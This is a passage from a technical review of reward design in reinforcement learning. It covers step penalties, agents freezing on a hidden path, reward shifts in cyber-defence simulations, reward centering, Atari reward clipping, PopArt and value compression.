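In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the safe form to try to eliminate step costs. They had language models rank pairs of situations by closeness to the goal, turned the rankings into scores, and rewarded an agent with the change in score from one step to the next. When the rankings contradict one another, the scores are nearly equal and the reward is close to zero. They argue that hand-set step penalties are very sensitive and specific to each task, and that this scheme can do without them.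 However, they kept a constant step penalty in five of their six test environments to stop agents from exploiting errors in the scores.

### Step costs in a chain of 60 squares

Sowerby and colleagues repeated the corridor experiment with 60 squares and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared three sets of rewards using the same measure as in the textbook grid. The third set came from their optimisation procedure.

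| Rewards | At the goal | Elsewhere | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | +1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| Both | +1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

The action gap, here the difference in value between going right and going left, is smallest at the far end of the corridor. There, a value of 1 at the goal is discounted to 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. A wasted step reduces this by another 5%, which makes the gap 0.0024. With the step penalty, a wasted step adds one more −1 at the end of the journey, which makes the gap 0.0485 after discounting. As expected, the step penalty and the combined rewards led to similar learning, and both led to better learning than the goal reward.

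The wider gap probably isn't what speeds up learning here, though Sowerby and colleagues take it as one sign of a good set of rewards. The step penalty of −1 is the step cost of 0.05 multiplied by 20. For the simple table-keeping agent that no rescaling affects, this only makes the gaps twenty times as wide. Such an agent must therefore learn faster because of the optimism. By the same arithmetic, the combined rewards are equivalent to a plain goal reward with starting values of about 0.95, against 1 for the step penalty, which would explain why the two did about equally well. The gap could matter more for a neural network, whose estimates always contain some error.

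Adding rewards along the way helped only when their sizes were right. When the researchers placed a subgoal every three squares and gave −0.7 at each of the 19 subgoals and −1 at other squares, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned significantly faster with rewards that rose gradually towards the goal than with the constant ones. When the procedure could set a separate reward for every square, it produced a jagged series that rose towards the goal but stayed below zero until the end, so that no square on the way could be more attractive than finishing. The agent did much worse with another series that also had a reward on every square but had an action gap near zero.

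The procedure's rewards for the textbook grid also sped up learning, although they barely changed the step penalty, which is 0.036 times the goal reward instead of the usual 0.04. The lava penalty rose from 1 to 1.63 times the goal reward.

### A penalty for falling off a hidden path

In the corridor, the agent receives a penalty for every step. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested a penalty that applies only to mistakes, and it had the opposite effect.

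The MysteryPath task is a grid with an invisible path from a fixed starting square to a goal. The agent can see its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same during an episode and changes for the next one, so the agent must find the safe squares by trial and error and remember them after each fall. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. In the basic version, reaching the goal gives +1 and everything else gives 0. In the penalty version, each step off the path also gives −1/128, or about −0.008, so the penalties total at most 1 per episode.

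Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network on each version, five with different memory designs and one without memory. Each combination had ten training runs of 20 million steps. They also tried two *novelty bonuses*, extra rewards for reaching something new. E3B gives a bonus at every step, and the bonus is larger when the current observation is less like earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a bonus only on the first visit to a place in an episode, and only if that place is less familiar from training than the previous one. The numbers are the shares of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training.

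| Network | Goal reward only | Penalty added | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The penalty reduced success to zero in all six. The agents kept moving fairly randomly, but only among squares they had learned were safe. For the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero and episodes lasted the full 128 steps. The error in the networks' value estimates also fell to nearly zero, because they predicted a return of 0 and the agents received 0, which left almost no error to learn from.

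Malegaonkar and colleagues say the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. This is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent that has to find the path will sometimes fall, so the penalty could make the best search policy slightly more cautious, but it can't make giving up the best policy. In the runs with penalty and E3B that the researchers examined for falls, GatedDeltaNet fell about 7 times per episode, which reduced its reward by 0.055, and reached the goal 63% of the time. Even GRU, with 14 falls and 22% success, did better than an agent that stays safe and earns nothing.

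By contrast, an untrained agent that falls on half of its 128 steps loses 0.5 in the episode, so it would have to reach the goal about half the time to break even. It rarely reaches the goal, so at its present skill it does better by staying on known squares, much as the wolf that couldn't yet hunt did better by crashing into the rock. But while the agent stays on those squares, its skill can't improve.

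Both bonuses, E3B and NovelD, got the agents moving again. The two best networks did about as well with penalty and bonus as with the bonus alone. Averaged over training, the E3B bonus per step was 2.6 times the size of the penalty, while the NovelD bonus was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses work by breaking the stagnation, not by outweighing the penalty. The averages don't quite settle this, because NovelD gives a bonus on few steps. If it gave one on one step in ten, the bonus on those steps would be three times the penalty. Those steps are first visits, where an agent has to decide whether to risk a fall. Neither bonus has the safe potential-based form, so either could in principle change which policy is best.

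The paper also reports that no run with the penalty and no bonus ever reached the goal, whereas runs with a bonus first reached it within the first few thousand steps. This timing is odd because training collects 8,192 steps before it first changes the policy, and 11 of the 12 first successes listed for runs with a bonus came earlier than that. Those agents must have succeeded by luck, and agents without a bonus were initially just as likely to do so. The final success rates seem safer to rely on, and they leave no doubt that the agents with the penalty and no bonus froze.

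A small positive reward for the wrong behavior did nearly as much harm. In another version, the agent got about +0.0008 each time it re-entered a square it knew. It could collect at most 0.16 this way, far less than the +1 at the goal, but success for the five networks with memory dropped to between 0.02 and 0.07. By contrast, a reward of +0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised success to 0.75 for RetNet and 0.67 for GatedDeltaNet without any bonus.

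### Two tasks where a penalty did no such harm

The researchers put a similar step cost on a second task, MemoryS13. The agent sees an object near its starting point, walks down a corridor to a junction, and must pick the matching object from two. Episodes last up to 845 steps, and the step cost was 1/845.

No network's score collapsed under the penalty. Three of the five networks with memory scored about 0.50 with and without it, the same as guessing at the junction. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but individual runs varied by more than that. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to this task having no place where the agent can stay without a penalty. Their appendix contradicts this, because the agent has a "done" action that carries no penalty and that it could repeat until time runs out.

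The more likely reason is that success comes easily in the corridor. An agent that reaches the junction and guesses gets +1 half the time. If the trip takes 50 moves, the step penalties total 0.06, so the trip is worthwhile even for an agent that remembers nothing. On the hidden path, an agent is penalized for many falls before it gets its first +1.

In MountainCar, a standard test, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, made it harder by extending the valley on the left into a deep trap. They trained a neural-network version of Q-learning using one of two rewards, either +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, or −1 per step and 0 at the goal. They mainly wanted to know whether returning the car to its starting point at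 random moments during training helps, and the answer depended on which reward they used.

With the goal reward, resets at a moderate rate made the car find the goal more often and learn faster. With the step penalty, resets made almost no difference, and very frequent ones were slightly harmful. Zhou and colleagues infer that finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle, since the penalty gives the network something to learn from at every step. In the ordinary, shallower valley, the car found the goal without help, and resets didn't help with either reward. Each setting had 2,048 training runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the results. The experiment doesn't measure how much faster the car learns with the step penalty, though, because the researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of exploration separately for each reward.

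### When the cost drives the agent on and when it stops it

Adding a third action, waiting, to the four-square corridor is enough to reproduce the freeze. Waiting gives a reward of 0, and the other moves still give −1. Suppose the agent again begins by trying left, then right, then left from square 2. This returns it to square 1, where both moves now have an estimate of −1 and waiting has an estimate of 0. The agent waits, and because the estimate for waiting stays at 0, it never moves again.

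A step cost therefore drives exploration when the agent can't avoid it by doing nothing. The agent's value estimate for each action it repeats falls until an untried action looks best. The car in the valley, for example, receives −1 wherever it is. When only risky or unfamiliar actions are penalized and the agent has an unpenalized alternative, its estimates for exploring fall while its estimate for the alternative stays the same. Small penalties in the Atari game *Pitfall!* put agents in a similar position.

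Even when the agent can avoid the step penalty by doing nothing, the penalty does little harm if the agent succeeds often enough while it is still unskilled. If an attempt incurs k penalties of size c and reaches a goal worth +1 with probability p, it beats doing nothing when p > kc. A designer can estimate p and kc by running an untrained agent for a few hundred episodes. The untrained agent's success rate is the one that matters, because an agent that stops trying never reaches the rate it could have achieved with training.

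Penalizing every step on the hidden path, not just falls, would mean agents could no longer avoid penalties by staying on safe squares. Malegaonkar and colleagues didn't try this, and it might not help much. They trained their agents with PPO, a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. PPO doesn't rank untried actions by a starting estimate, so an equal penalty on every step doesn't encourage it to try them. At best, such agents would probably succeed about as often as they did with the goal reward alone, which was 20% of the time or less. If the grid also had a pit near the start, a penalty on every step could lead an unskilled agent to enter it, as in the textbook grid.

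## Moving the zero in agents that defend computer networks

On the hidden path, a tiny penalty for mistakes was enough to make agents stay on safe squares. Agents that defend computer networks also learn mostly from penalties, but doing nothing doesn't help them, because an attacker keeps taking over machines while they wait.

Researchers train these agents in simulated networks called cyber gyms. One of the most widely used is CAGE 2, the setting of a public competition. Its network has three groups of machines with firewalls between them: users' computers, company servers, and an operational group that contains one critical server. The attacker starts on a user's computer and tries to reach and disrupt the critical server. At each step, the defender can look for intruders, remove one, restore a machine to its original state or set up a decoy.

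The defender loses between 0.1 and 1 point for each machine the attacker controls, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts the critical server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because this interrupts the people using it. Its reward is 0 on any other step. No event gives a positive reward, so the highest possible return is 0.

### A positive reward for quiet steps

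In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) replaced the reward of 0 with +0.1 in one experiment and +1.0 in another, leaving all the penalties unchanged. They started with the agent that had won the CAGE 2 competition, which learns with PPO and picks its decoys by a fixed rule. They trained it 15 times in each setting, for 75,000 episodes, against two scripted attackers. Bline knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for the critical server, while Meander explores each group of machines before moving on.

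To compare the agents fairly, the researchers scored all of them with the original penalties. These are the average scores over 100 steps, where closer to zero is better:

| Reward for a quiet step | Against Bline | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| +0.1 | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| +1.0 | −15.85 | −17.21 |

The standard deviations were 4 to 7 points, and the small gains against Bline were not statistically significant. The agents also didn't exploit the new reward by, for example, avoiding scans that might reveal an intruder.

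Only the reward for a quiet step changed, so the shift was not uniform. With the original rewards, a step with an intruder on a user's computer scores 0.1 less than a quiet step, and a step with a disrupted critical server scores 10 less, a difference 100 times as large. With +1.0 for a quiet step, the differences are 1.1 and 11, so the server's is only 10 times as large. Restoring a machine also becomes worthwhile sooner. Originally, restoring a user's computer lowers the reward by 1 and saves 0.1 per step, which makes up the loss after ten clean steps. With the +1.0 reward, restoring lowers it by 2, the penalty of 1 plus the forgone reward of 1, but saves 1.1 per step, which makes up the loss after two. The agent therefore had a somewhat different task, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the sign.

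Changing the size of the penalties had a larger effect. When all the penalties were divided by ten, which puts them between −1 and 0, agents learned more slowly against Bline but ended with about the same score. Against Meander, they scored −43.70 instead of −17.00. Multiplying the penalties by ten gave −17.24, which was not significantly different from −17.00.

Dividing every reward by ten can't change which policy is best, so the poor result must come from how the agent learned. Bates and colleagues suggest that the smaller penalties gave too weak a signal. Their training method also includes a fixed bonus for randomness, which has more influence when rewards are smaller. They used the same settings throughout, so a retuned agent might still do well with penalties between −1 and 0.

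### Fewer penalties

The same three researchers, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, ran a larger experiment in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026). They compared five reward functions, mostly in a simpler gym called Yawning Titan, where the network is a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks on 90% of steps, always successfully. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy. Every episode lasts 100 steps.

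Scores based on five different reward functions aren't comparable, so the researchers counted the machines the attacker held. For each step, they used the higher of the counts during the step and at its end. The usual scoring uses only the count at the end, so it misses a machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step. The last column gives the researchers' count for the extended version, averaged over all network sizes and three orders of play (attacker first, defender first and random).

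| Reward function | Reward per step | Machines held |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every machine | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | both of the above | 2.00 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine the attacker holds | 6.29 |
| Complex dense negative | the same, with extra costs for the defender's actions | 6.21 |

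When the attacker moved first in the 50-machine network, all 25 training runs with the sparse positive reward and all 25 with the sparse positive-negative reward found the best possible policy, but none of the runs with the other three rewards did.

A sparse reward usually means one that is 0 almost all the time, but a good defender can collect the +1 here at every step because each episode starts with a clean network. As the defender improves, the attacker no longer captures every machine, so the sparse negative reward disappears and the agent has nothing more to learn from. Bates and colleagues advise against sparse negative rewards for this reason. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general, because few tasks start in or near the goal state.

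The advantage was much smaller in a faster version of CAGE 2. The attacker held 1.29 machines on average when the defender was trained with the sparse positive reward and 1.41 when it was trained with the standard penalties. In the worst 5% of cases, the attacker held more machines with the sparse positive reward, 3.11 compared with 2.02. It also disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. But the attacker spent most of its time on users' computers, and the defender restored machines 66 times per episode instead of 86, even though restoring carried no penalty. If a disrupted server is as bad as the original −10 implies, the standard penalties produced the better defender. Measured by the original rewards, it lost 0.99 per step on average, while the one trained with the sparse positive reward lost 1.37.

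### Sign or sparsity?

All three rewards that did badly in Yawning Titan contain only penalties, so the sign itself might have been the problem. To test this, Bates and colleagues shifted two of the rewards in a network of ten machines. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, which gives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. They added 10 to the dense negative reward, which gives +1 for each machine the attacker doesn't hold. Because every episode has the same length, neither shift can change which policy is best. These are the numbers of machines the attacker held when decoys were available:

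| Reward | Range | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sparse positive, minus 1 | −1 to 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Dense negative | −10 to 0 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |
| Dense negative, plus 10 | 0 to 10 | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

Moving either reward across zero made little difference, while the gap between the sparse and dense rewards stayed large. So the positive sign doesn't explain why the sparse positive reward worked.

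Bates and colleagues credit sparsity instead, but whether a reward is sparse depends on where zero is. After the shift, a poor defender gets −1 on nearly every step, so the reward is no longer sparse in the usual sense. Both versions still separate only a clean network from any other. The sparse negative reward also separates only two cases, total defeat and everything else, which can't help a competent defender improve.

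The size of the rewards could also explain part of the gap. The dense rewards span a range of 10 in this network and 50 in the largest one, while the sparse positive reward spans 1. The penalty isn't divided by the number of machines in any of the dense rewards, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of scale.

The two studies' results are compatible, although the later paper describes the earlier results as inconclusive. The 2023 experiment added a positive reward but kept the detailed penalties. This changed little, as the sign ablation would suggest. The improvement in 2026 came from removing the detailed penalties, a change not tested in 2023.

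### Why a shift can still affect learning

Bates and colleagues then tested a wider range of shifts, from adding 0.5 to the sparse positive reward to subtracting 1.5. At first the shift significantly affected performance, which they traced to a detail of the software. PPO trains a policy and value estimates together, and the standard implementation caps the combined size of the changes to both. When a shift moves the true values far from zero, correcting the value estimates uses up most of the cap, so the policy barely changes.

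With the discount factor of 0.92 used in the analysis, subtracting 1.5 from every reward lowers the value of a network that stays under the attacker's control from 0 to −18.75. The shift also increased the changes to the value estimates from 4.3 to 14.4 times the size of the changes to the policy. If a single cap limited the combined size of both changes, the policy would change roughly a third as much per update as it would without the shift.

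The researchers then gave the policy and the value estimates separate networks and separate caps, and adjusted some other settings. After these changes, most shifts made little difference. In the hardest case, with decoys and a random order of play, subtracting 1.5 still left the attacker with 4.98 machines, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 for the other shifts. The paper doesn't explain why subtracting 1 had done little harm in the sign ablation, which apparently used the standard software.

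*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* tested a much larger shift on simulated robots. Adding 100 to every reward lowered the final score in 59 of 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though not every drop was statistically significant. On a four-legged robot that resets whenever it flips over, two of the four algorithms did worse than random movement. Subtracting 100 had similar effects. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a shift of 100 moves every value by 10,000.

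The direction of a shift also matters, because it acts like a change in the agent's starting estimates. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the corridor result on optimistic starting values to neural networks. Subtracting b from every reward is equivalent to starting the value estimates b/(1 − γ) higher, and adding b is equivalent to starting them lower by the same amount. Low starting estimates make an agent cautious, which is useful when it learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't test its guesses. Sun and colleagues found that positive shifts improved existing algorithms in that setting.

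*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested reward shifts in an agent that adjusts the settings of an evolutionary search program while it runs. Positive shifts failed completely on problems larger than size 50, whereas a shift of −3 helped at size 100. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) attributes such results to optimistic and pessimistic starting values, as Sun and colleagues do. Positive shifts may also fail because episodes in this kind of problem usually end when the search succeeds, so a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, as in the textbook grid. This cannot happen in Yawning Titan, where episodes have a fixed length of 100 steps.

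### Extra penalties for a robot arm

When a shift changes only some of the rewards, its effect can look like an effect of sign. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target. The usual reward is −1 for each step the object is off target and 0 for each step it is on target. During training, they added an extra reward at randomly chosen steps, then tested the arm without it.

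The more often an extra −1 occurred, the more it helped. An extra +1 hurt performance, and the arm arguably stopped learning when the +1 occurred on more than half of the steps. The best result came from an extra −5 on half of the off-target steps, and the second best from an extra −10 on 30% of them. These two cases have similar average off-target rewards, −3.5 and −4. Beyond that, more frequent or larger penalties made performance worse.

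The training method suggests a simpler explanation than the benefit of adversity that Vargas and colleagues describe. It relabels failed attempts as successes by treating the place the object reached as the target. About 80% of the training examples were relabelled this way, and their reward stayed at 0 whatever the researchers added elsewhere. With an extra −1 on every step, an ordinary failure earns −2, so the gap between failure and a relabelled success doubles. With an extra +1, a failure earns 0, so the reward no longer distinguishes it from a relabelled success. Vargas and colleagues expect that raising the relabelled reward to +1 would have reduced the harm. All the agents trained from the same random seed, so some of the smaller differences between settings could be due to chance.

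### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centering, the method of Naik and colleagues, removes the offset that a uniform shift creates. In a continuing task, the value of a situation has two parts:

value = average reward/(1 − γ) + the situation's advantage or disadvantage relative to the average

In the earlier loop of three situations, the average reward is 1, so the first part is 100 when γ is 0.99. Subtracting the average reward from each reward leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Adding a constant to every reward raises the average by the same constant, so the subtraction cancels it.

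A simple running average of the rewards works when the agent is learning about the policy it follows. But Q-learning learns about the best policy while the agent explores with another one, so the running average can be wrong. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the policy the agent was learning about earned 0.25 per step, but the data came from a policy that earned about 0.5. When γ is 0.99, an error of 0.25 in the average shifts every value by 25.

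To fix this, they update the average with the prediction error instead of the raw reward:

error = reward − average + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present one)

new average = old average + η × α × error

Here α is the learning rate and η (eta) is a constant that sets how fast the average moves. If rewards keep exceeding what the estimates predict, the average rises along with the values.

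In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, centering removed the harm from the large shift. The average gains when rewards weren't shifted exaggerate its benefit. For example, the SAC algorithm improved by 158% on average over 15 tasks, but by only 7% with one swimming task excluded. A discount factor very close to 1 still hurt performance in these larger tasks, though much less than without centering. Centering could also be an alternative to separate caps in Yawning Titan, where all episodes have the same length, but Bates and colleagues didn't test it.

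### Does zero mean anything to the agent?

For an ideal agent in a continuing task or one of fixed length, zero marks nothing real, because a designer can move it without changing the best policy. A learning agent does have reference points, such as its starting estimates, the value its software assigns after an episode ends and, if rewards are centered, its average reward. These come from the learning method and don't have to match the number the designer calls neutral. Animals seem to be different, since pain is more than a smaller amount of pleasure. One proposed explanation is that strong signals of either kind use the body's energy, so it is efficient for ordinary events to feel neutral. A computer uses no more energy to store a reward of 1 than a reward of 0, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a natural zero in artificial agents. A designer can still give zero a practical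 meaning by tying it to a particular choice, such as declining to answer a question.

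## Game scores squeezed into the range in Atari and Go

The designers of the cyber gyms chose every reward and could change any that caused trouble. Atari games come with their own scoring, which varies enormously from game to game. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives the highest possible score as 10 for Surround and 89 million for Video Pinball. Anyone who wants a single agent design to learn all these games has to decide how to handle the differences in scale.

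### One learning rate for every game

The AI company DeepMind faced this problem with DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the lookup table. The network takes the last four frames of the game and estimates the value of each action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games, using the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for all of them. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

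The researchers made only one change to the games, and only during training. They set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. Atari scores change by whole points, so this is the same as clipping each reward at −1 and 1.

In Pong, each point is worth +1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating one ghost can be worth 1,600, so a learning rate that suits Pong would cause damagingly large changes to the network's weights. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that the problem grows faster than the rewards. If all the rewards double, the errors double, and so do the weights that the last layer needs. The changes to the earlier layers are proportional to both, so they quadruple.

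The same researchers measured the typical size of these changes in 57 games. Without clipping, it varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced that factor to almost 10,000, which was evidently small enough for one learning rate to work.

### Scoring often instead of scoring high

Clipping shrinks large rewards more than small ones, so it can change which policy is best, whereas dividing every reward in a game by the same number would not. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can't tell rewards of different sizes apart. It learns to maximise roughly the number of times it scores minus the number of times it loses points.

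*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a one-throw bowling game in which the original reward is the number of pins that fall. With clipping, one pin is worth as much as ten, so any policy that reliably hits at least one pin is optimal. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) says clipping partly hides the reward, since the agent receives the same reward for outcomes worth 1 and 1,000 points, even if they come from very different situations.

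In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts as well. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) gives the values as 10 points for a pellet and 200 to 1,600 for a ghost. (The 2016 paper gives 25 for a pellet.) If an agent has time either to catch a 1,600-point ghost or to eat five pellets, the ghost is worth 32 times as much in the real game. After clipping, the ghost is worth 1 and the five pellets are worth 5, so the agent should ignore the ghost. DeepMind's agent trained on clipped rewards ate pellets and never chased ghosts.

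### PopArt

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement for clipping. It rescales what the network has to predict and leaves the rewards alone. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

Training moves each value estimate towards a target, Y, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. PopArt keeps a running average of these targets, μ (mu), and a measure of their spread, σ (sigma). The network outputs a normalised number, g, and the real value estimate is σg + μ. For each new target Y, the algorithm takes four steps.

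1. It updates the statistics. With a small step size β, the new average is μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY. The running average of the squared targets is ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY², and the new spread is σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).
2. It adjusts the last layer of the network to cancel the effect of the new statistics. Each weight w becomes wσ/σ′, and the layer's constant term b becomes (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′. Every real value estimate is then exactly what it was before.
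3. It normalises the target to (Y − μ′)/σ′ and compares it with the network's output.
4. It changes the weights in the usual way, in proportion to this normalised error.

Suppose the average μ is 0, the spread σ is 1 and the step size β is 0.01, and the agent eats its first 1,600-point ghost. If the next situation has a value of zero, the target is 1,600. The new average is 16 and the new spread is about 159, so the normalised target is (1,600 − 16)/159, and the network has to correct an error of about 10 instead of 1,600. No normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is 9.95 here and about 100 with the step size of 0.0001 used in the Atari experiments.

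Without the second step, the new statistics would change every other estimate too. An estimate of 0.5 for a quiet corner of the maze would jump to 0.5 × 159 + 16, or about 96, because of a ghost somewhere else. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on a simpler problem, in which a network had to output numbers up to 1,023 and, once every thousand examples, 65,535. The complete method did much better than a version without the second step, whose errors on ordinary numbers rose after each large one.

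PopArt converts its outputs back to real values before using them, so the agent still aims for the game's own score. The typical size of the weight changes also varied far less across the 57 games, mostly staying between 1 and 20.

### Where removing the clipping helped and where it hurt

For the main experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. They trained it on each of the 57 games and compared the usual clipped agent with one that had PopArt and no clipping. These are some of the average scores:

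| Game | Clipped | PopArt, no clipping | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent hunted ghosts and nearly doubled its score. In Star Gunner, it did worse than random play, which scores 664. Across all 57 games, it matched or beat the clipped agent in 32. Relative to human scores, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean was +34%, so a few very large gains account for most of the average improvement.

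In Time Pilot, an agent trained on the real score ended up with a lower score than one trained on clipped rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that the first agent, which used PopArt, learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so they took account of only the next dozen or so seconds, and within that time shooting the mothership was the better choice. Clipping removed the mothership's larger reward, and with it the incentive to make this short-sighted choice.

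The comparison changes two things at once, since the PopArt agent had both normalised targets and unclipped rewards. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* separates them, in a harder setting where a single agent has to learn all 57 games. The numbers from *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) are median scores, where 100% is human level:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
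|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | about 60% | about 0% |
| With PopArt | 110% | 101% |

PopArt raised the median score by about 50 percentage points even when rewards were clipped. Clipping makes ghosts and pellets worth the same, so this gain can't come from the difference between them. One likely reason for the gain is that games also differ in how often they give rewards, which clipping doesn't change. With PopArt, removing the clipping lowered the median slightly.

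So for Atari as a whole, counting rewards works about as well as adding up their values. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the games' design, because in many of them collecting a lot of rewards of any size is a good way to play. Someone designing rewards for other tasks can't assume that the same holds there.

PopArt can also fail when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, the game with the falling fruit, with A2C, a standard learning algorithm. When the rewards were multiplied by 1,000, plain A2C scored 0.002 and A2C with PopArt scored 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. With ordinary rewards, both did well. When the rewards were multiplied by 0.001, both scored less than 0.01, about the same as random play. One possible cause is that programmers often set a minimum for σ to avoid numerical errors. If the rewards are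 much smaller than this minimum, dividing by it leaves them too small to learn from.

### Pitfall

In Pitfall, an explorer runs through a jungle looking for treasure. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) describes it as one of the hardest Atari games for learning agents. The game has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions incur small penalties. The treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each, 3,500 on average, and the maximum score is 112,000.

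Clipping turns a treasure into +1 and a one-point loss into −1. As on the hidden path, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds the total penalties divided by the final reward. With clipped rewards, one penalty along the way cancels out the treasure, so searching is never better than standing still. With the real scores, an average treasure is worth 3,500 points, so an attempt with ten one-point penalties is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 0.3% of the time.

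Before Go-Explore, no learning agent had scored above zero on Pitfall, except with human demonstrations or in a version of the game without randomness. Agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. *First return, then explore* (2020) names Pitfall and Skiing as games where clipping causes problems, because the size of each reward reflects how important that reward is.

Clipping alone can't explain the poor scores on Pitfall and Skiing. In the PopArt experiments, the clipped agent scored −29.9 on Pitfall and the unclipped agent scored −2.6. Both had learned to avoid penalties (random play scores −229), but neither had learned to collect treasure. An agent that never finds a treasure receives only zeros and penalties, so the treasure's true value can't affect what it learns. In Skiing, the unclipped agent scored −13,585, which was worse than the clipped agent's −9,022.

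The agents that eventually did well had help finding the treasure. Pohlen and colleagues gave their agent recordings of a human player, and it scored 3,997. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them by resetting the game, and explores from there with random actions. When the archive recorded the explorer's position and room number, the search visited all 255 rooms and found routes worth 70,264 points on average. A neural network trained on shortened versions of those routes scored 59,494. When the search had only a shrunken image of the screen to tell places apart, it reached 22 rooms and found no treasure.

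Because the search doesn't learn from prediction errors, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. *First return, then explore* makes use of this by first searching a game to find roughly how high its scores can go, before any network has to learn from them.

### Square roots and logarithms

A less drastic alternative to clipping is to compress large numbers while keeping their order. Pohlen and colleagues did this with the function

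h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

where sign(z) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. A value of 1,600 becomes √1,601 − 1 + 16, or about 55. A value of 10 becomes 2.4. A ghost is then worth about 23 pellets, where the real game makes it worth 160 and clipping makes it worth one.

They applied the function to the values the network predicts, not to the rewards. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the network's estimate for the next situation back to ordinary points, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the total again:

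target = h(reward + γ × h⁻¹(estimate for the next situation))

The agent therefore adds up real points and compresses only the total it stores. Pohlen and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the task involves no chance, because compression never changes which of two totals is larger.

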